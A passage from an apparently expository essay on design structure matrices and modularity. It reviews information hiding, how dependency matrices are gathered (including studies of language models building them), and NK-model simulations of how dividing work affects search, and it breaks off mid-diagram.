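Matrices this small are also a weak test of whether language models are useful for optimization. Thebeau's cost is a sum over modules, so a computer can build the lowest-cost partition of 19 components from the lowest-cost partitions of smaller sets. This is certain to find the best partition and takes about 580 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. But the work roughly triples with each additional component, so the method becomes impractical long before a hundred components. Language models would be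 more valuable for matrices of that size, but neither study tested one that large.

### Removing dependencies

Reordering and regrouping leave the dependencies unchanged. Whitney, Yassine and colleagues argue in *Do-It-Right-First-Time (Draft) Approach To Design Structure Matrix (DSM) Restructuring* (2002) that a DSM's biggest benefit may come from "rewiring" the work, which means redefining how its parts relate. They base this on two projects in the car industry.

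The computer scientist David Parnas gave the classic example in 1972, when he compared two ways to divide a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text and produces every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the back. "Red wall clock" also gives "wall clock red" and "clock red wall". The program then sorts the versions alphabetically and prints them.

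The obvious division follows the steps of the work, with modules for input, shifting, sorting and output, and another to run them in turn. All of them read the same tables in memory, so they all have to know how the tables store the text. In Parnas's alternative, only a line storage module knows this. The other modules ask it for a particular character of a particular word in a particular line, and they work in the same way however it stores the text. Parnas then considered which modules a programmer would have to rewrite after various changes:

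| Change | Division by steps | Parnas's division |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | Input | Input |
| Text no longer all in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Characters packed differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Shifted lines stored in full, not as an index | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Lines sorted only when needed | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas concluded that designers should start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, not by drawing a flowchart, and then give each decision a module that hides it from the others. This principle became known as information hiding. He reached it by reasoning about one program, which he thought a good programmer could write in a week or two. He did not measure how long programmers took to make the changes. He also warned that his division could make the program run much more slowly if every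 request for a character went through an ordinary procedure call.

Even with information hiding, every module in Parnas's division depends on the agreed way to ask for a character. If that changes, programmers may have to rewrite all the modules. The method works because it replaces dependencies on decisions that are likely to change with a dependency on one that is likely to stay the same.

Baldwin and Clark call decisions of this kind design rules. Designers fix them early, and everyone working on a module obeys them without further negotiation. Their best-known example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM decided in advance how programs and attached devices would communicate with the processors, so its teams could design processors, disk drives and printers separately. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) name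 three purposes of a modular design: making complexity manageable, allowing people to work in parallel and preparing for an uncertain future. Design rules help with the last purpose because a team can later replace its module with a better one that obeys the same rules.

In the six-task example, the teams responsible for {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} could agree on the results of A and C before they start, so that neither has to wait for the other. The agreement also breaks the loop between B and C, since C can no longer change. But the best result for C still depends on B. If the first team later finds a better solution for B that needs a different C, it has to give up that solution or break the agreement and disrupt F. Teams can reduce this risk by fixing only the part of C that F depends on and leaving the rest open.

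### Where the marks come from

All these methods assume that the marks are right, and collecting them takes a lot of work. Bank and Herber (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented (Knowledge Graph), and Large Language Model-Driven Design Structure Matrix (DSM)*, cite a jet engine at Pratt & Whitney whose marks took a doctoral student four months to collect, and a Xerox printing system with 84 components whose marks took 140 hours.

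Most engineers build a DSM by interviewing the people who do the work. Interviews can reveal undocumented dependencies, but they miss any that nobody has noticed, and people may not mention what seems obvious to them. Design documents are easier to search and can contain dependencies that experts overlook, but they usually describe the intended design and omit the shortcuts and workarounds in the real one.

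For software, a program can fill in the marks by recording which files call or import which others. This is fast and complete for the kinds of link it looks for, but it can miss a link between two files that don't refer to each other but rely on the same date format or have to run in a certain order. Records of past changes can reveal such links, because programmers have often changed the two files together. These records also show coincidences, such as two unrelated repairs saved at the same time, and they cannot show a dependency that has not yet caused a change.

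Sequencing is very sensitive to such errors. If an interviewer misses the dependency of C on B, the loop disappears from the example and the planner schedules C before B, with no plan for rework. An extra mark can do even more damage. If someone wrongly records that A depends on E, every task can affect every other, so all six become a single loop. Clustering is more robust in this case. The false mark adds to the cost, but with ρ = 1 the three pairs are still the lowest-cost partition. A planner can therefore test a result by removing the least certain marks one at a time and checking whether the blocks change.

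### Matrices built by language models

Reading documents and asking about every pair of components is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix* (Edwin Koh, 2023) describes Auto-DSM, a program that searches a set of documents for passages about each pair and asks a model whether the two are linked. On a diesel engine, its answers agreed with a matrix made by hand in 357 of 462 cells, or 77.3%. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs in real matrices are not linked. In a matrix of 22 components, like this one, a program that always answered "no link" would be right in 81% of the cells if each component depended on four others. Overall accuracy therefore mostly measures how well a program identifies unrelated pairs. Recall, the share of real dependencies that the program finds, matters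 more for planning.

Koh (2025), in *Retrieving Asymmetrical Indirect Links Through Large Language Models*, reported recall for a much easier task. The text described in plain sentences which of five points in a water network supplied which others. The models had to find both direct links and those that ran through other points:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Cells with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
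| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 81.9% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 98.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 71.3% |

GPT-4o reported no false links, but it missed almost one in five real ones. Llama 3 did best on the cells it filled in, but it left more than a quarter of the cells without a usable answer, mostly because it gave "don't know" responses. Those responses may be a more useful kind of failure than missed links, because an engineer can see which cells to check.

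Bank and Herber tested five models on a power screwdriver and a small satellite. Given a list of the components, the best model for each product got about 80% of cells right for the screwdriver and 89% for the satellite, not counting cells it marked as unsure. The best scores were lower when the models also had to identify the components. Some of the apparent improvements in that task came from the scoring, which dropped parts that did not match the reference list. Giving the models more documents did not reliably help, and results got much worse when the question did not specify which kind of relationship to look for.

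Language models show a similar weakness. *From What to How* (2026) tested how well they turn written requirements into a class diagram, which shows a program's main parts and the links between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.7 to 0.85 for identifying the parts but only 0.34 to 0.72 for the associations between them. A list of parts can therefore look complete while many of the dependencies are missing.

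The leading models of late 2026 are much newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3 and would probably score higher on these tests, but they would not remove every error, because some errors come from the documents and the questions. Potters and Hofman (2026), in *Auto-DSM Under the Lens*, compared generated matrices with manually checked ones for an invented system and a refrigerator. Well-structured text gave highly repeatable results. Ambiguous text, inconsistent definitions of a dependency and changes in prompt wording affected the answers, and the models sometimes invented links or answered when they should have abstained. Repeating the question is a poor check on such errors, because a model may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time.

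## What a partition allows search to find

In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi (2005) model how the division of work affects how good a solution people can reach. People in the model improve a solution by trial and error. The division of work determines which changes they can try together, and some divisions prevent them from ever reaching the best solution.

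### How the model works

Marengo and Dosi describe a problem as N components with two settings each, as in the NK model, but they need only a ranking of the configurations, not a value for each.

A decomposition scheme is a set of blocks that together contain every component. Blocks may overlap, unlike the modules of a partition. The size of a scheme is the number of components in its largest block. The finest scheme gives each component its own block and has size 1, while the undivided scheme puts all N components in one block and has size N.

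The searcher picks a block, changes one or more of its components and leaves everything else alone. The searcher keeps the change if the whole configuration ranks higher than before and undoes it otherwise, then picks a block again.

A configuration is a local optimum for a scheme if no change inside a single block improves it. The local peaks of the NK model are the local optima of the finest scheme. One configuration is reachable from another if a series of improvements, each inside one block, leads from the second to the first. A scheme solves the problem if the best configuration is reachable from every starting point, which means that no other configuration is a local optimum.

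Because every change must improve the whole, the search can't return to a design it has already left, as it might if each module judged changes by its own results. But it can get stuck on an inferior solution. A more powerful engine may make an aircraft worse until designers adapt the other parts, so a team that controls only the engine will reject it. Marengo and Dosi point out that a market in components has the same problem. An aircraft maker has no reason to buy a more powerful engine that makes its present aircraft worse.

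### A three-component example

Marengo and Dosi illustrate the model with this ranking. The last two columns list the improvements open to a searcher at each configuration:

| Rank | Configuration | Improvements by changing one component | Extra improvements by changing 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | none |
| 2 | 010 | none | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 100, 010 | none |
| 4 | 011 | 010 | none |
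| 5 | 001 | 011 | none |
| 6 | 000 | 100, 010, 001 | 110 |
| 7 | 111 | 110, 011 | 001 |
| 8 | 101 | 100, 001, 111 | 011 |

Under the finest scheme, both 100 and 010 are local optima. A search that starts at 010, 011 or 001 always ends at 010. From 110, 000, 111 or 101, it can end at either optimum, depending on which component the searcher tries first. If all eight starting points are equally likely and the searcher picks components at random, the search finds the best configuration five times in sixteen.

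With the blocks {1, 2} and {3}, the search always reaches the top. A searcher at 010 can change components 1 and 2 together and move to 100, and every other configuration below the top also has an improvement available. From 111, for instance, the search might go to 011, then 010, then 100. Which components share a block matters as well as the size of the blocks, because pairing 2 with 3, or 1 with 3, leaves a search at 010 stuck there.

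The successful scheme still separates components that depend on each other. The best setting for components 1 and 2 is 10 when component 3 is 0, and 01 when component 3 is 1. The best setting for component 3 also depends on the other two. Marengo and Dosi describe the blocks of a successful scheme as perfectly isolated, but their definition requires only that the search never gets stuck.

Page (1996), in *Two measures of difficulty*, used a stricter test for problems that people solve in parallel. Each block must have a setting that never makes the whole worse, however the other components are set. By that test, the three-component problem cannot be divided. Page's second measure is for work done in sequence, and the two can differ greatly. Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999), in *Interdependencies, nearly decomposability and adaptation*, give an example with five components. The best setting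 of the first is clear from the start, the best setting of the second becomes clear once the first is right, and so on. One person can settle all five in order, but five people working at the same time cannot rely on their separate results.

### Perfect and good-enough divisions

Some problems have no useful division. If the second-best configuration differs from the best in every component, a searcher who reaches it can improve only by changing every component at once, which only the undivided scheme allows. In the example, this would happen if 011 ranked second.

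Less extreme problems can also resist division. In *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*, Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000) found that in NK problems with a K of only 1 or 2, the smallest successful scheme had a size of N or just below. Frenken and colleagues generated 100 problems with 12 components and a low K, and by Page's parallel measure the largest block had to contain 11.89 components on average. A few dependencies per component are enough to connect nearly everything if they are spread across the whole problem, but even many dependencies don't prevent division if they all fall inside separate groups.

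A problem is much easier to divide if people will accept a good solution instead of the best one. In the three-component example, the finest scheme works for someone who would accept either of the top two configurations, because those are its only local optima. In general, a scheme is good enough if people would accept all its local optima. Relaxing the standard never rules out a scheme that already worked, so the smallest workable size either falls or stays the same. Marengo and Dosi tested this on 100 random 12-component problems that had no perfect division. Accepting any of the best few percent of configurations allowed considerably smaller blocks, and each component removed from a block halves the number of settings to try in it.

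For a completely random ranking, the formula for the number of local peaks also works for larger blocks, with N + 1 replaced by m + 1, where m is the number of configurations within one move. The average local optimum then beats a share of about (m + 1)/(m + 2) of all configurations. For 12 components, this gives:

| Scheme | Configurations within one move | Expected local optima | Share of configurations that the average local optimum beats |
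|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 | 12 | 315 | 93% |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 18 | 216 | 95% |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 28 | 141 | 97% |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 45 | 89 | 98% |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 126 | 32 | 99% |
| 1 block of 12 | 4,095 | 1 | 100% |

Even with the finest partition, search usually finds a configuration better than most alternatives. Whether the gap between it and the top configurations matters depends on how much more they are worth, which a ranking doesn't show.

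People can also change the scheme during the search. Marengo and Dosi prove that once a search is close enough to a local optimum, a finer scheme can usually reach it, and more quickly. The exception is when the last step requires changing every component of a largest block at once, as in the move from 010 to 100. They suggest this may help explain why new industries often begin with firms that do everything themselves and later split into specialists. Large blocks help firms find a good design, which they can then refine using smaller blocks. Their model is consistent with that history but does not test this explanation.

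### Speed against quality

Marengo and Dosi compared the finest and the undivided schemes on a 12-component problem with no perfect division. The finest scheme improved quickly and led for roughly the first 180 attempts, but it soon reached a local optimum and stayed there. The undivided scheme improved slowly and found the best configuration only after more than 3,000 attempts.

The published curves show one typical run of each scheme, and the early lead depends on the kind of problem. If configurations are ranked completely at random, changing one component is no more likely to produce an improvement than changing all twelve, so small changes give no early lead. Small changes help when similar configurations tend to have similar ranks, as in an NK problem with a moderate K.

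Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, provide firmer evidence from a problem with 40 components in separate blocks of five. They divided the problem into single components for 100 simulated searchers, into the correct blocks of five for another 100, and into blocks of ten for a third 100. After 10,000 attempts, all the searchers with the correct blocks had found the best configuration, and none of the others had. Each had tried at most one in 110 million of the possible configurations. Over the first few hundred attempts, however, the searchers with single components were ahead.

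An early lead can be decisive if competition eliminates slow starters. Brusoni and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced the 20 worst performers with newcomers every 50 attempts. Each newcomer copied a successful searcher's scheme but started from a random configuration, so slower schemes were repeatedly at risk of removal before their advantage appeared. The most finely divided scheme took over the population, although it could not find the best solution and the correct scheme could.

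Selection does not always favour divisions that are too fine. Marengo and colleagues ran a similar contest between six schemes on 12-component problems, removing the worst 30 of 180 searchers every ten attempts. When the problem consisted of separate blocks of two, three, four or six components, the matching scheme usually won. Finer schemes displaced the correct one only when the correct scheme was to leave the problem undivided. The two experiments differ in problem size, the schemes compared and selection timing, so it is unclear which difference changed the result.

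Frenken and colleagues tested an intermediate case, with three groups of four components and a single one-way link from each group to another. Because of these links, no perfect division existed. Searchers who ignored them and used three blocks of four still did best under selection. Even those who wrongly used four blocks of three beat the undivided search. For a nearly decomposable problem, an imperfect division can be more useful than a search that accounts for every dependency but takes too long.

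Marengo and Dosi also let 100 organizations with random schemes compete, and found that several different schemes survived indefinitely. They took this as evidence that competition need not lead to a single best form of organization. But part of that diversity came from the experiment's design, which added five newcomers with random schemes every ten attempts.

A searcher can sometimes escape a local optimum without changing the blocks, by temporarily accepting a worse result. In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) simulated searchers who changed one of 12 components at a time and occasionally accepted a slightly worse result. When components depended heavily on one another, these searchers eventually did better than those who accepted only improvements. When components were independent, they did worse, because there were no local optima to escape. Lock-in therefore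 depends on both the partition and the rule for accepting changes.

### When the problem keeps changing

Marengo and Dosi next replaced the ranking at regular intervals with a new one that could be divided in the same way. The more often they did this, the coarser the schemes that survived. With very frequent changes, undivided search took over even when every component was independent and the finest scheme could have solved each problem perfectly.

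One of their test problems shows why. It reads each 12-digit configuration as a binary number, and higher numbers are better, so changing any 0 to 1 is always an improvement. Suppose a change in the problem leaves a searcher at a random position in the new ranking. The table gives the average share of the way from the worst configuration to the best that the searcher has then reached, if the undivided search tries configurations at random:

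| Attempts since the change | One component at a time | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 | 68% | 86% |
| 10 | 79% | 92% |
| 20 | 91% | 95% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 97.6% |

Undivided search recovers faster because a random jump from a poor position is likely to be a large improvement. Search that changes single components overtakes it after 33 attempts, but only if the problem stays the same for that long.

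Brusoni and colleagues found a similar pattern when a change affected only half of 100 components and the searchers knew which half. They concluded that modular search is a poor choice in volatile environments, contrary to Baldwin and Clark's view that modularity helps firms deal with uncertainty.

This conclusion assumes that an attempt to change all 12 components costs no more than an attempt to change one, which is rarely true of real products or organizations. It also assumes that the searchers make one attempt at a time, although working in parallel is a main reason for dividing work. If 12 teams could each test their own component simultaneously, they would solve the binary-number problem in a single round. The results show that small steps can be too slow after a sudden change, but not that a firm with many teams working in parallel would be too slow.

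The industrial cases that Brusoni and colleagues describe show both the benefits and the limits of modularity. Rolls-Royce divided the compression work in its jet engines among three shafts, each turning at its own best speed, while its competitors used two. It raised the thrust of this more modular design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds, while Pratt & Whitney and General Electric had to develop new engine families. Fujitsu bought parts for its disk drives from outside suppliers but kept researching the whole system, and so managed a change in technology that required a new design. A firm that only improves its modules may never discover that a different arrangement would be better. Brusoni and colleagues count such missed opportunities among the drawbacks of modularity, along with the expense of writing design rules and testing modules.

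### Is finding the right division harder than solving the problem?

Marengo and Dosi write that it is easy to prove that computing the best division is harder than solving the problem itself, but they do not give the proof. Their 2000 paper with colleagues makes the same claim only in a parenthesis. They do describe a procedure for finding the smallest successful scheme. It ranks all the configurations, starts with the finest scheme and checks whether the best configuration is reachable from all the others. If it isn't, the procedure merges the smallest blocks that caused the failure and checks again. The best configuration is already known from the ranking before the first check, so this procedure is no use for finding it, though that does not rule out a quicker method.

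A weaker version of the claim holds if people can learn about a problem only by testing configurations. As long as one configuration remains untested, it might be the best, so they can't be certain that they have solved the problem. They also can't be certain that a scheme for dividing the problem works, because the untested configuration might differ too much from the best one found so far to be reached by changing a single block. Making sure that the scheme works therefore takes almost as many tests as making sure that the problem is solved.

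For people who know something about the dependencies, finding the division can be far easier than finding the solution without it. Suppose a correct DSM shows that 12 binary decisions fall into three separate groups of four. Anyone can read the groups off the DSM without testing any configurations, and then has to try only 3 × 16 = 48 settings instead of 4,096.

Tests can also reveal the groups if people can measure how good each configuration is, not just rank them. Two decisions interact if changing both has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Checking all 66 pairs from one starting point takes 79 tests: the starting configuration, 12 with one change and 66 with two. In an NK problem, this finds every pair that jointly affects a contribution, barring an extraordinary coincidence. Testing the 48 settings as well brings the total to at most 127. In practice, the method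 would miss some dependencies because measurements contain errors and some interactions appear only in particular circumstances.

Even rough knowledge of how components depend on each other can improve a search. In simulations reported in *Dealing with complexity* (2015), searchers who began with a few components and gradually added the rest often ended with better results than those who considered everything from the start. This was especially true if they began with the components that influence many others and left the highly dependent ones until later, but the advantage could disappear under time pressure. In a DSM, the influential components have many marks in their columns, and the highly dependent ones have many marks in their rows.

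One can also describe the problem differently. Marengo and colleagues prove in the 2000 paper that every problem has a description under which the finest scheme solves it. In the three-component example, one could number the configurations from worst to best in binary, so that 101 becomes 000, 010 becomes 110 and 100 becomes 111. Changing any 0 to 1 in the new code is then an improvement. But writing the code requires knowing the complete ranking, and its digits don't correspond to separate real decisions. For example, changing the last digit of the new code 110 means changing components 1 and 2 together. The proof shows how much a good description could help but gives no method for finding one.

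Designers can also create a division instead of discovering one. Frenken and Mendritzki (2011), in *Optimal modularity*, consider nine components that all depend on one another, so that finding the best configuration takes 2⁹ = 512 periods. They suppose that designers reorganize the system into three modules of three components, connected only through three added interface standards. For each of the eight possible sets of standards, teams can optimize the modules in parallel in eight periods, so the whole search takes 64 periods. With nine modules and nine standards, it would take 1,024, twice as long as with no modules. These figures leave out the time needed to design the standards, and the reorganized system's best configuration may be worse than the original's.

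## What happens with too many or too few modules

Marengo and Dosi's searchers keep a change only if it improves the whole, so a bad division leaves them stuck. But real teams often judge a change by its effect on their own part of the work. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated such teams and found that when designers split the work too finely, each team's improvements keep disrupting the other teams' work, and the firm may never settle on a design.

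### The experiment

The simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five true modules of six decisions each. Within a true module, every decision depends on the other five. A few one-way links join the true modules, so the system is nearly decomposable. The decisions' values come from an NK model.

The designers do not know this structure, so they guess how many modules there are. The simulation then divides the list of decisions into that many equal, consecutive groups. Ethiraj and Levinthal tried 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30 modules. A design with more than five is overmodular, and one with fewer is undermodular.

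In each period, every team picks one of its module's decisions at random. A module's score is the average contribution of its decisions, and the team can predict how switching the chosen decision would change that score if no other team changed anything. It makes the switch if the score would rise. All teams do this at once, so a firm with 30 modules tries 30 changes per period and a firm with one module tries one.

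Modules have a different role here than blocks do in Marengo and Dosi's model. A block limits which decisions a searcher can change together. Here a team changes only one decision at a time, and the module's boundary determines whose results the team considers. A firm with a single module judges each change by the results of the whole firm. This is the most integrated search in this model, but it is also how Marengo and Dosi's searchers behave under the finest scheme, which they treat as the most divided.

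### How one team's gain becomes another's loss

Suppose two decisions depend on each other and a designer has given each to a separate team:

| Configuration | Team 1's score | Team 2's score | Value of the whole | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 00 |
| 00 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 01 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 11 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 10 |

The best configuration is 10, but team 1 can raise its own score from 0.4 to 0.7 by switching its decision to 0. That lowers team 2's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the firm's value from 0.65 to 0.50. Team 2 then switches its decision to raise its own score, which lowers team 1's. After four periods the firm is back at 10, and the cycle repeats. The firm's average value over the cycle is 0.50, no better than picking configurations at random. If the teams took turns and kept only changes that raised the firm's value, they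 would reach 10 from any starting point and stay there. When contributions are drawn at random, one such table in eight has no configuration at which both teams would stop.

But some disturbance can be useful. In the three-decision example from the first section, a firm that judged changes by their effect on the whole could get stuck at 111, worth 0.70, because the best configuration, 100, was two changes away. If each decision has its own team, the third team will move the firm from 111 to 110, because this raises the team's own contribution from 0.5 to 0.6. The firm's value drops to 0.63, but now the second team can gain by switching too. Its switch takes the firm to 100, worth 0.83, where no team wants to change.

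### Results for seven designs

Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each design 100 times for 100 periods. The table combines their results with two measures of how badly each design fits the true structure. One is the share of dependencies inside the true modules that the design cuts. The other is the expected number of resting points, which are configurations where no team could raise its own score by switching one decision. Both measures leave out the few links between true modules.

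| Modules | True modules cut | Dependencies cut | Resting points | Value at period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 64,000 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 2 | 21% | 14,000 | No significant difference from five |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 64,000 | 0.680 |
| 6 | 5 | 47% | 2,100 | No significant difference from five |
| 10 | 5 | 60% | 1,000 | Significantly below five |
| 15 | 5 | 80% | 75 | Significantly below five |
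| 30 | 5 | 100% | 1 | Cycles between 0.565 and 0.575 |

The number of resting points can be calculated in the same way as the number of local peaks. If a team controls s decisions of a true module, the chance that none of its s switches would raise its score is 1/(s + 1). With five correct modules, each of the 64 settings of a true module is a resting point with probability 1/7, so each module has about nine resting points and the firm has about 64,000. With 30 modules, each team controls one decision and is satisfied with probability 1/2, so on average one of the billion or so configurations would satisfy all 30 teams.

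Firms with 30 modules hardly improved after period 10. Individual firms' performance rose and fell in waves, which the averages mostly hide. The finest division leaves too few points where search can stop in this model, whereas it leaves too many in Marengo and Dosi's.

A firm with one module has the same resting points as a firm with the correct five, but takes longer to reach them because it tries one change per period instead of five. At period 25, the firms with one and 30 modules were furthest behind. The 30-module firm never caught up, but the one-module firm reached 0.6847 by period 1,000, slightly above the 0.680 at which the five-module firm had levelled off.

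Even a firm with the correct modules does not reach the best design. If the links between the true modules are ignored, the best configuration of such a system has an average value of about 0.77. The five-module firm ends well below that because its teams change one decision at a time and get stuck on local peaks within their own modules.

### The number of modules and where they begin

When modules are equal, consecutive groups, a design with the wrong number of modules can also have boundaries in the wrong places. The three-module design has boundaries after decisions 10 and 20, which fall inside the second and fourth true modules, so it joins some decisions that could be separate and separates others that belong together. Each of the five boundaries in the six-module design falls inside a different true module. Only the designs with 10, 15 and 30 modules simply split the true modules into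 equal pieces.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also tried modules of unequal size, but preferred equal ones because they wanted to separate the effect of having the wrong number of modules from the effect of assigning decisions to the wrong modules. Equal modules do not separate the two effects in the 30-decision system. A cleaner test of undermodularity would join whole true modules without splitting any, as some of their additional runs did. For example, in a system of 48 decisions with six true modules, each half of a two-module design contains three whole true modules. They report quite similar results for the larger systems, so misplaced boundaries probably do not explain why large modules did better than small ones. In the main experiment, the misplaced boundaries put the three-module design at a disadvantage.

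The six-module result is harder to interpret. This design cuts almost half the dependencies inside the true modules, yet it did not perform significantly differently from the correct five-module design. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that small deviations from the true structure do less damage, but the six-module design is close to that structure only in its number of modules. The result suggests that firms can tolerate many cut dependencies as long as each team still controls several decisions that belong together.

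### Copying modules from other firms

Firms can also improve by recombination, which means replacing one of their modules with another firm's corresponding module. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated groups of ten firms that divided their decisions the same way but started from different random settings. In one version, a firm compared two modules and kept the one with the higher score. In another, it was more likely to copy from firms that were successful as a whole. A third version combined the two.

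With the five correct modules, comparing module scores brought large gains in the early periods, and the teams' own search then added smaller ones. Copying from successful firms without comparing modules helped little in a group of ten, because the firms soon became too similar to learn from one another. It worked better among 100 firms, which had more variety.

When firms only copied, without searching for themselves, having too few modules became worse than having too many. A firm with one module can only copy another firm entirely, so it cannot do better than the best of the ten starting configurations, which is worth about 0.58 on average. Firms with the five correct modules can combine the best of ten versions of each, which is worth about 0.68 if one ignores the links between modules. Smaller modules allow still more combinations, though a decision that worked well in one firm may not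 suit the other decisions in another.

When firms both copied and searched, too many modules again did more harm than too few. The five-module design levelled off at 0.718, and the designs with 1, 3, 6 and 10 modules levelled off between 0.69 and 0.71. The designs with 15 and 30 modules improved only slightly on their starting values, because copying and search tended to undo each other's changes.

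Ethiraj and Levinthal fitted straight lines to these results and found that each excess module lowered the score by 0.0075, while each missing module lowered it by 0.0059. The difference per module is small, but overmodularity is much more dangerous in this experiment because designers can choose up to 25 modules too many and at most four too few. On the fitted lines, those extremes lower the score by about 0.19 and 0.02 respectively. Undermodular designs scored 0.075 higher on average than overmodular ones, but that figure depends heavily on the two most finely divided designs. Designs with one module and ten modules had similar scores.

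### When competitors copy

A division that makes modules easy to improve separately may also help competitors copy them. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated 100 firms, each with 24 decisions in four modules and 120 dependencies between decisions. They put all the dependencies inside the modules, moved three to run between modules, or scattered all 120 at random. After 100 periods of separate search, they stopped the search and let the worst tenth of firms copy modules from the best tenth.

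Moving three dependencies barely affected how well firms searched, while scattering them all made search much less successful. The effect on copying was quite different:

| Dependencies | Gap between best and worst firms before copying | After copying modules | After also copying the links between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inside modules | 0.10 | Disappears | Disappears |
| Three of 120 between modules | 0.11 | Narrows but persists | Almost disappears |
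| Scattered | 0.20 | Widens | Persists |

The links between modules differed from firm to firm, so a module that worked well for a leading firm could fit badly with an imitator's other decisions. When the dependencies were scattered, copying even made the imitators worse. Ethiraj and colleagues conclude that nearly modular designs offer the best balance for innovators, because teams can still improve their modules while competitors find it harder to copy the whole.

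In the airline industry, competitors quickly matched price cuts and frequent flier programmes, which had little to do with an airline's other activities. Copying parts of Southwest Airlines' strategy brought less benefit, because its short direct flights, quick turnarounds and standardized aircraft supported one another. IBM may have had the opposite problem with its System/360. The computer's modular design sped up innovation, but it also allowed other companies to sell compatible devices that competed with IBM's own.

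The advantage of near-modularity depends on how firms copy. Imitators eventually caught up completely with nearly modular firms if they judged each copied module by its effect on the whole firm and also copied the links between modules. If imitators copied about a tenth of the decisions inaccurately, even fully modular firms kept some of their lead. A firm may therefore not need these links to protect it from imitation if its modules are hard to copy, and the links may not be enough if competitors understand how the modules work together.

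### Should designers err towards integration?

Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who don't know the true structure to prefer too much integration to too much modularity. They cite Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson's research on patents, which found that intermediate levels of modularity tend to produce the most useful inventions. That finding supports a trade-off, but not the claim that too much modularity is the worse error.

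Their main illustration is Intel's Itanium chip, which fits the model well but does not test it, because nobody knows what the chip's true modules were and no other team designed the same chip with fewer modules. Boundaries in the wrong places could have caused the same trouble even if the number of modules was right. The project also shows why recombination may be of limited use inside a company. Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard backed a single design, at an estimated cost of $5 billion, so they had no rival version to take better modules from.

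The advice also depends on work that the model leaves out. In the model, a one-module firm can check how a switch affects all 30 contributions as easily as it can check the effect on one. Real engineers would have to consult many colleagues or rely on a manager who understands the whole product. Large teams also need more meetings and supervision. At period 100, the one-module firm is ahead of the 30-module firm by roughly 0.09. That ranking would reverse if coordination took enough time and effort. However, Ethiraj and Levinthal expect firms that divide work too finely to lose time later in testing and integration, which the model also leaves out.

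Competition can reward the opposite choice. In Brusoni and colleagues' contest, searchers whose modules were too small drove out those with the correct modules. However, the searchers judged every change by its effect on the whole, so one module could not gain at the expense of the rest.

Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, repeated both kinds of simulation to find out why their results differed. The search method that Brusoni and colleagues used got much of its advantage from changing several decisions in a module at once. Judging changes by their effect on the whole organization also helped, but only when combined with these larger changes, because a firm that judges single changes this way avoids disturbing other modules but soon gets stuck on a local peak. If managers don't know whether the modules fit the task, Fang and Kim recommend changing several decisions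 in one module at a time and letting someone responsible for the whole organization judge the result. If the modules do fit, they recommend letting the module's own manager judge it. A firm that is unsure of its modules may therefore do better to change how it evaluates its teams' work than to merge the teams, provided that someone can assess the whole.

Rewards can have a similar effect. In *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, Leitner (2023) simulated five agents who shared 15 decisions and could pass decisions to one another. Each agent's reward was

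a × (own average) + (1 − a) × (average of everyone else's decisions)

When agents make three decisions each, a = 1 rewards them only for their own results, as in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, while a = 0.2 makes the reward equal to the value of the whole. When rewards gave more weight to other agents' results, agents who tried to group interdependent decisions did no better than agents with a fixed allocation, and agents who traded decisions for immediate gain did better than both. Allocating decisions according to their dependencies thus mattered less once rewards reflected the harm agents caused elsewhere.

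A firm can also divide its work for a while and reunite it later. *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (Siggelkow and Levinthal, 2003) compared centralized firms, firms with two independent divisions, and firms that began with two divisions and later reintegrated them. When interactions ran throughout the firm, temporary division gave the best long-term results. The three-decision example suggests that this is because separate teams can move the firm away from 111, where a centralized firm would stay, and reintegration then stops them from disturbing a good configuration once they find it.

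## Why the pattern of interactions matters as well as their number

Ethiraj and Levinthal kept the dependencies fixed and varied the modules. Rivkin and Siggelkow instead varied the dependencies. They gave a simulated firm twelve yes-or-no decisions, arranged the same number of dependencies in ten patterns, and counted the local peaks in each. Most earlier NK studies of firms had placed the dependencies at random. Random placement suits genes whose interactions nobody knows, but managers and engineers often know which of their decisions interact.

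Here are small versions of six of the patterns, each with six decisions and twelve dependencies. A square marks each dependency, and a decision's row again shows what it depends on.

```
Centralized      Hierarchical     Random
- ■ ■ · · ·      - · · · · ·      - · ■ · · ■
■ - ■ · · ·      ■ - · · · ·      ■ - · · ■ ·
■ ■ - · · ·      ■ ■ - · · ·      · · - ■ ■ ·
■ ■ · - · ·      ■ ■ ■ - · ·      · ■ · - · ■
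■ ■ · · - ·      ■ ■ ■ · - ·      ■ · ■ · - ·
■ ■ · · · -      ■ ■ ■ · · -      · · ■ · ■ -

Block-diagonal   Diagonal         Dependent
- ■ ■ · · ·      - · · · · ·      - ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
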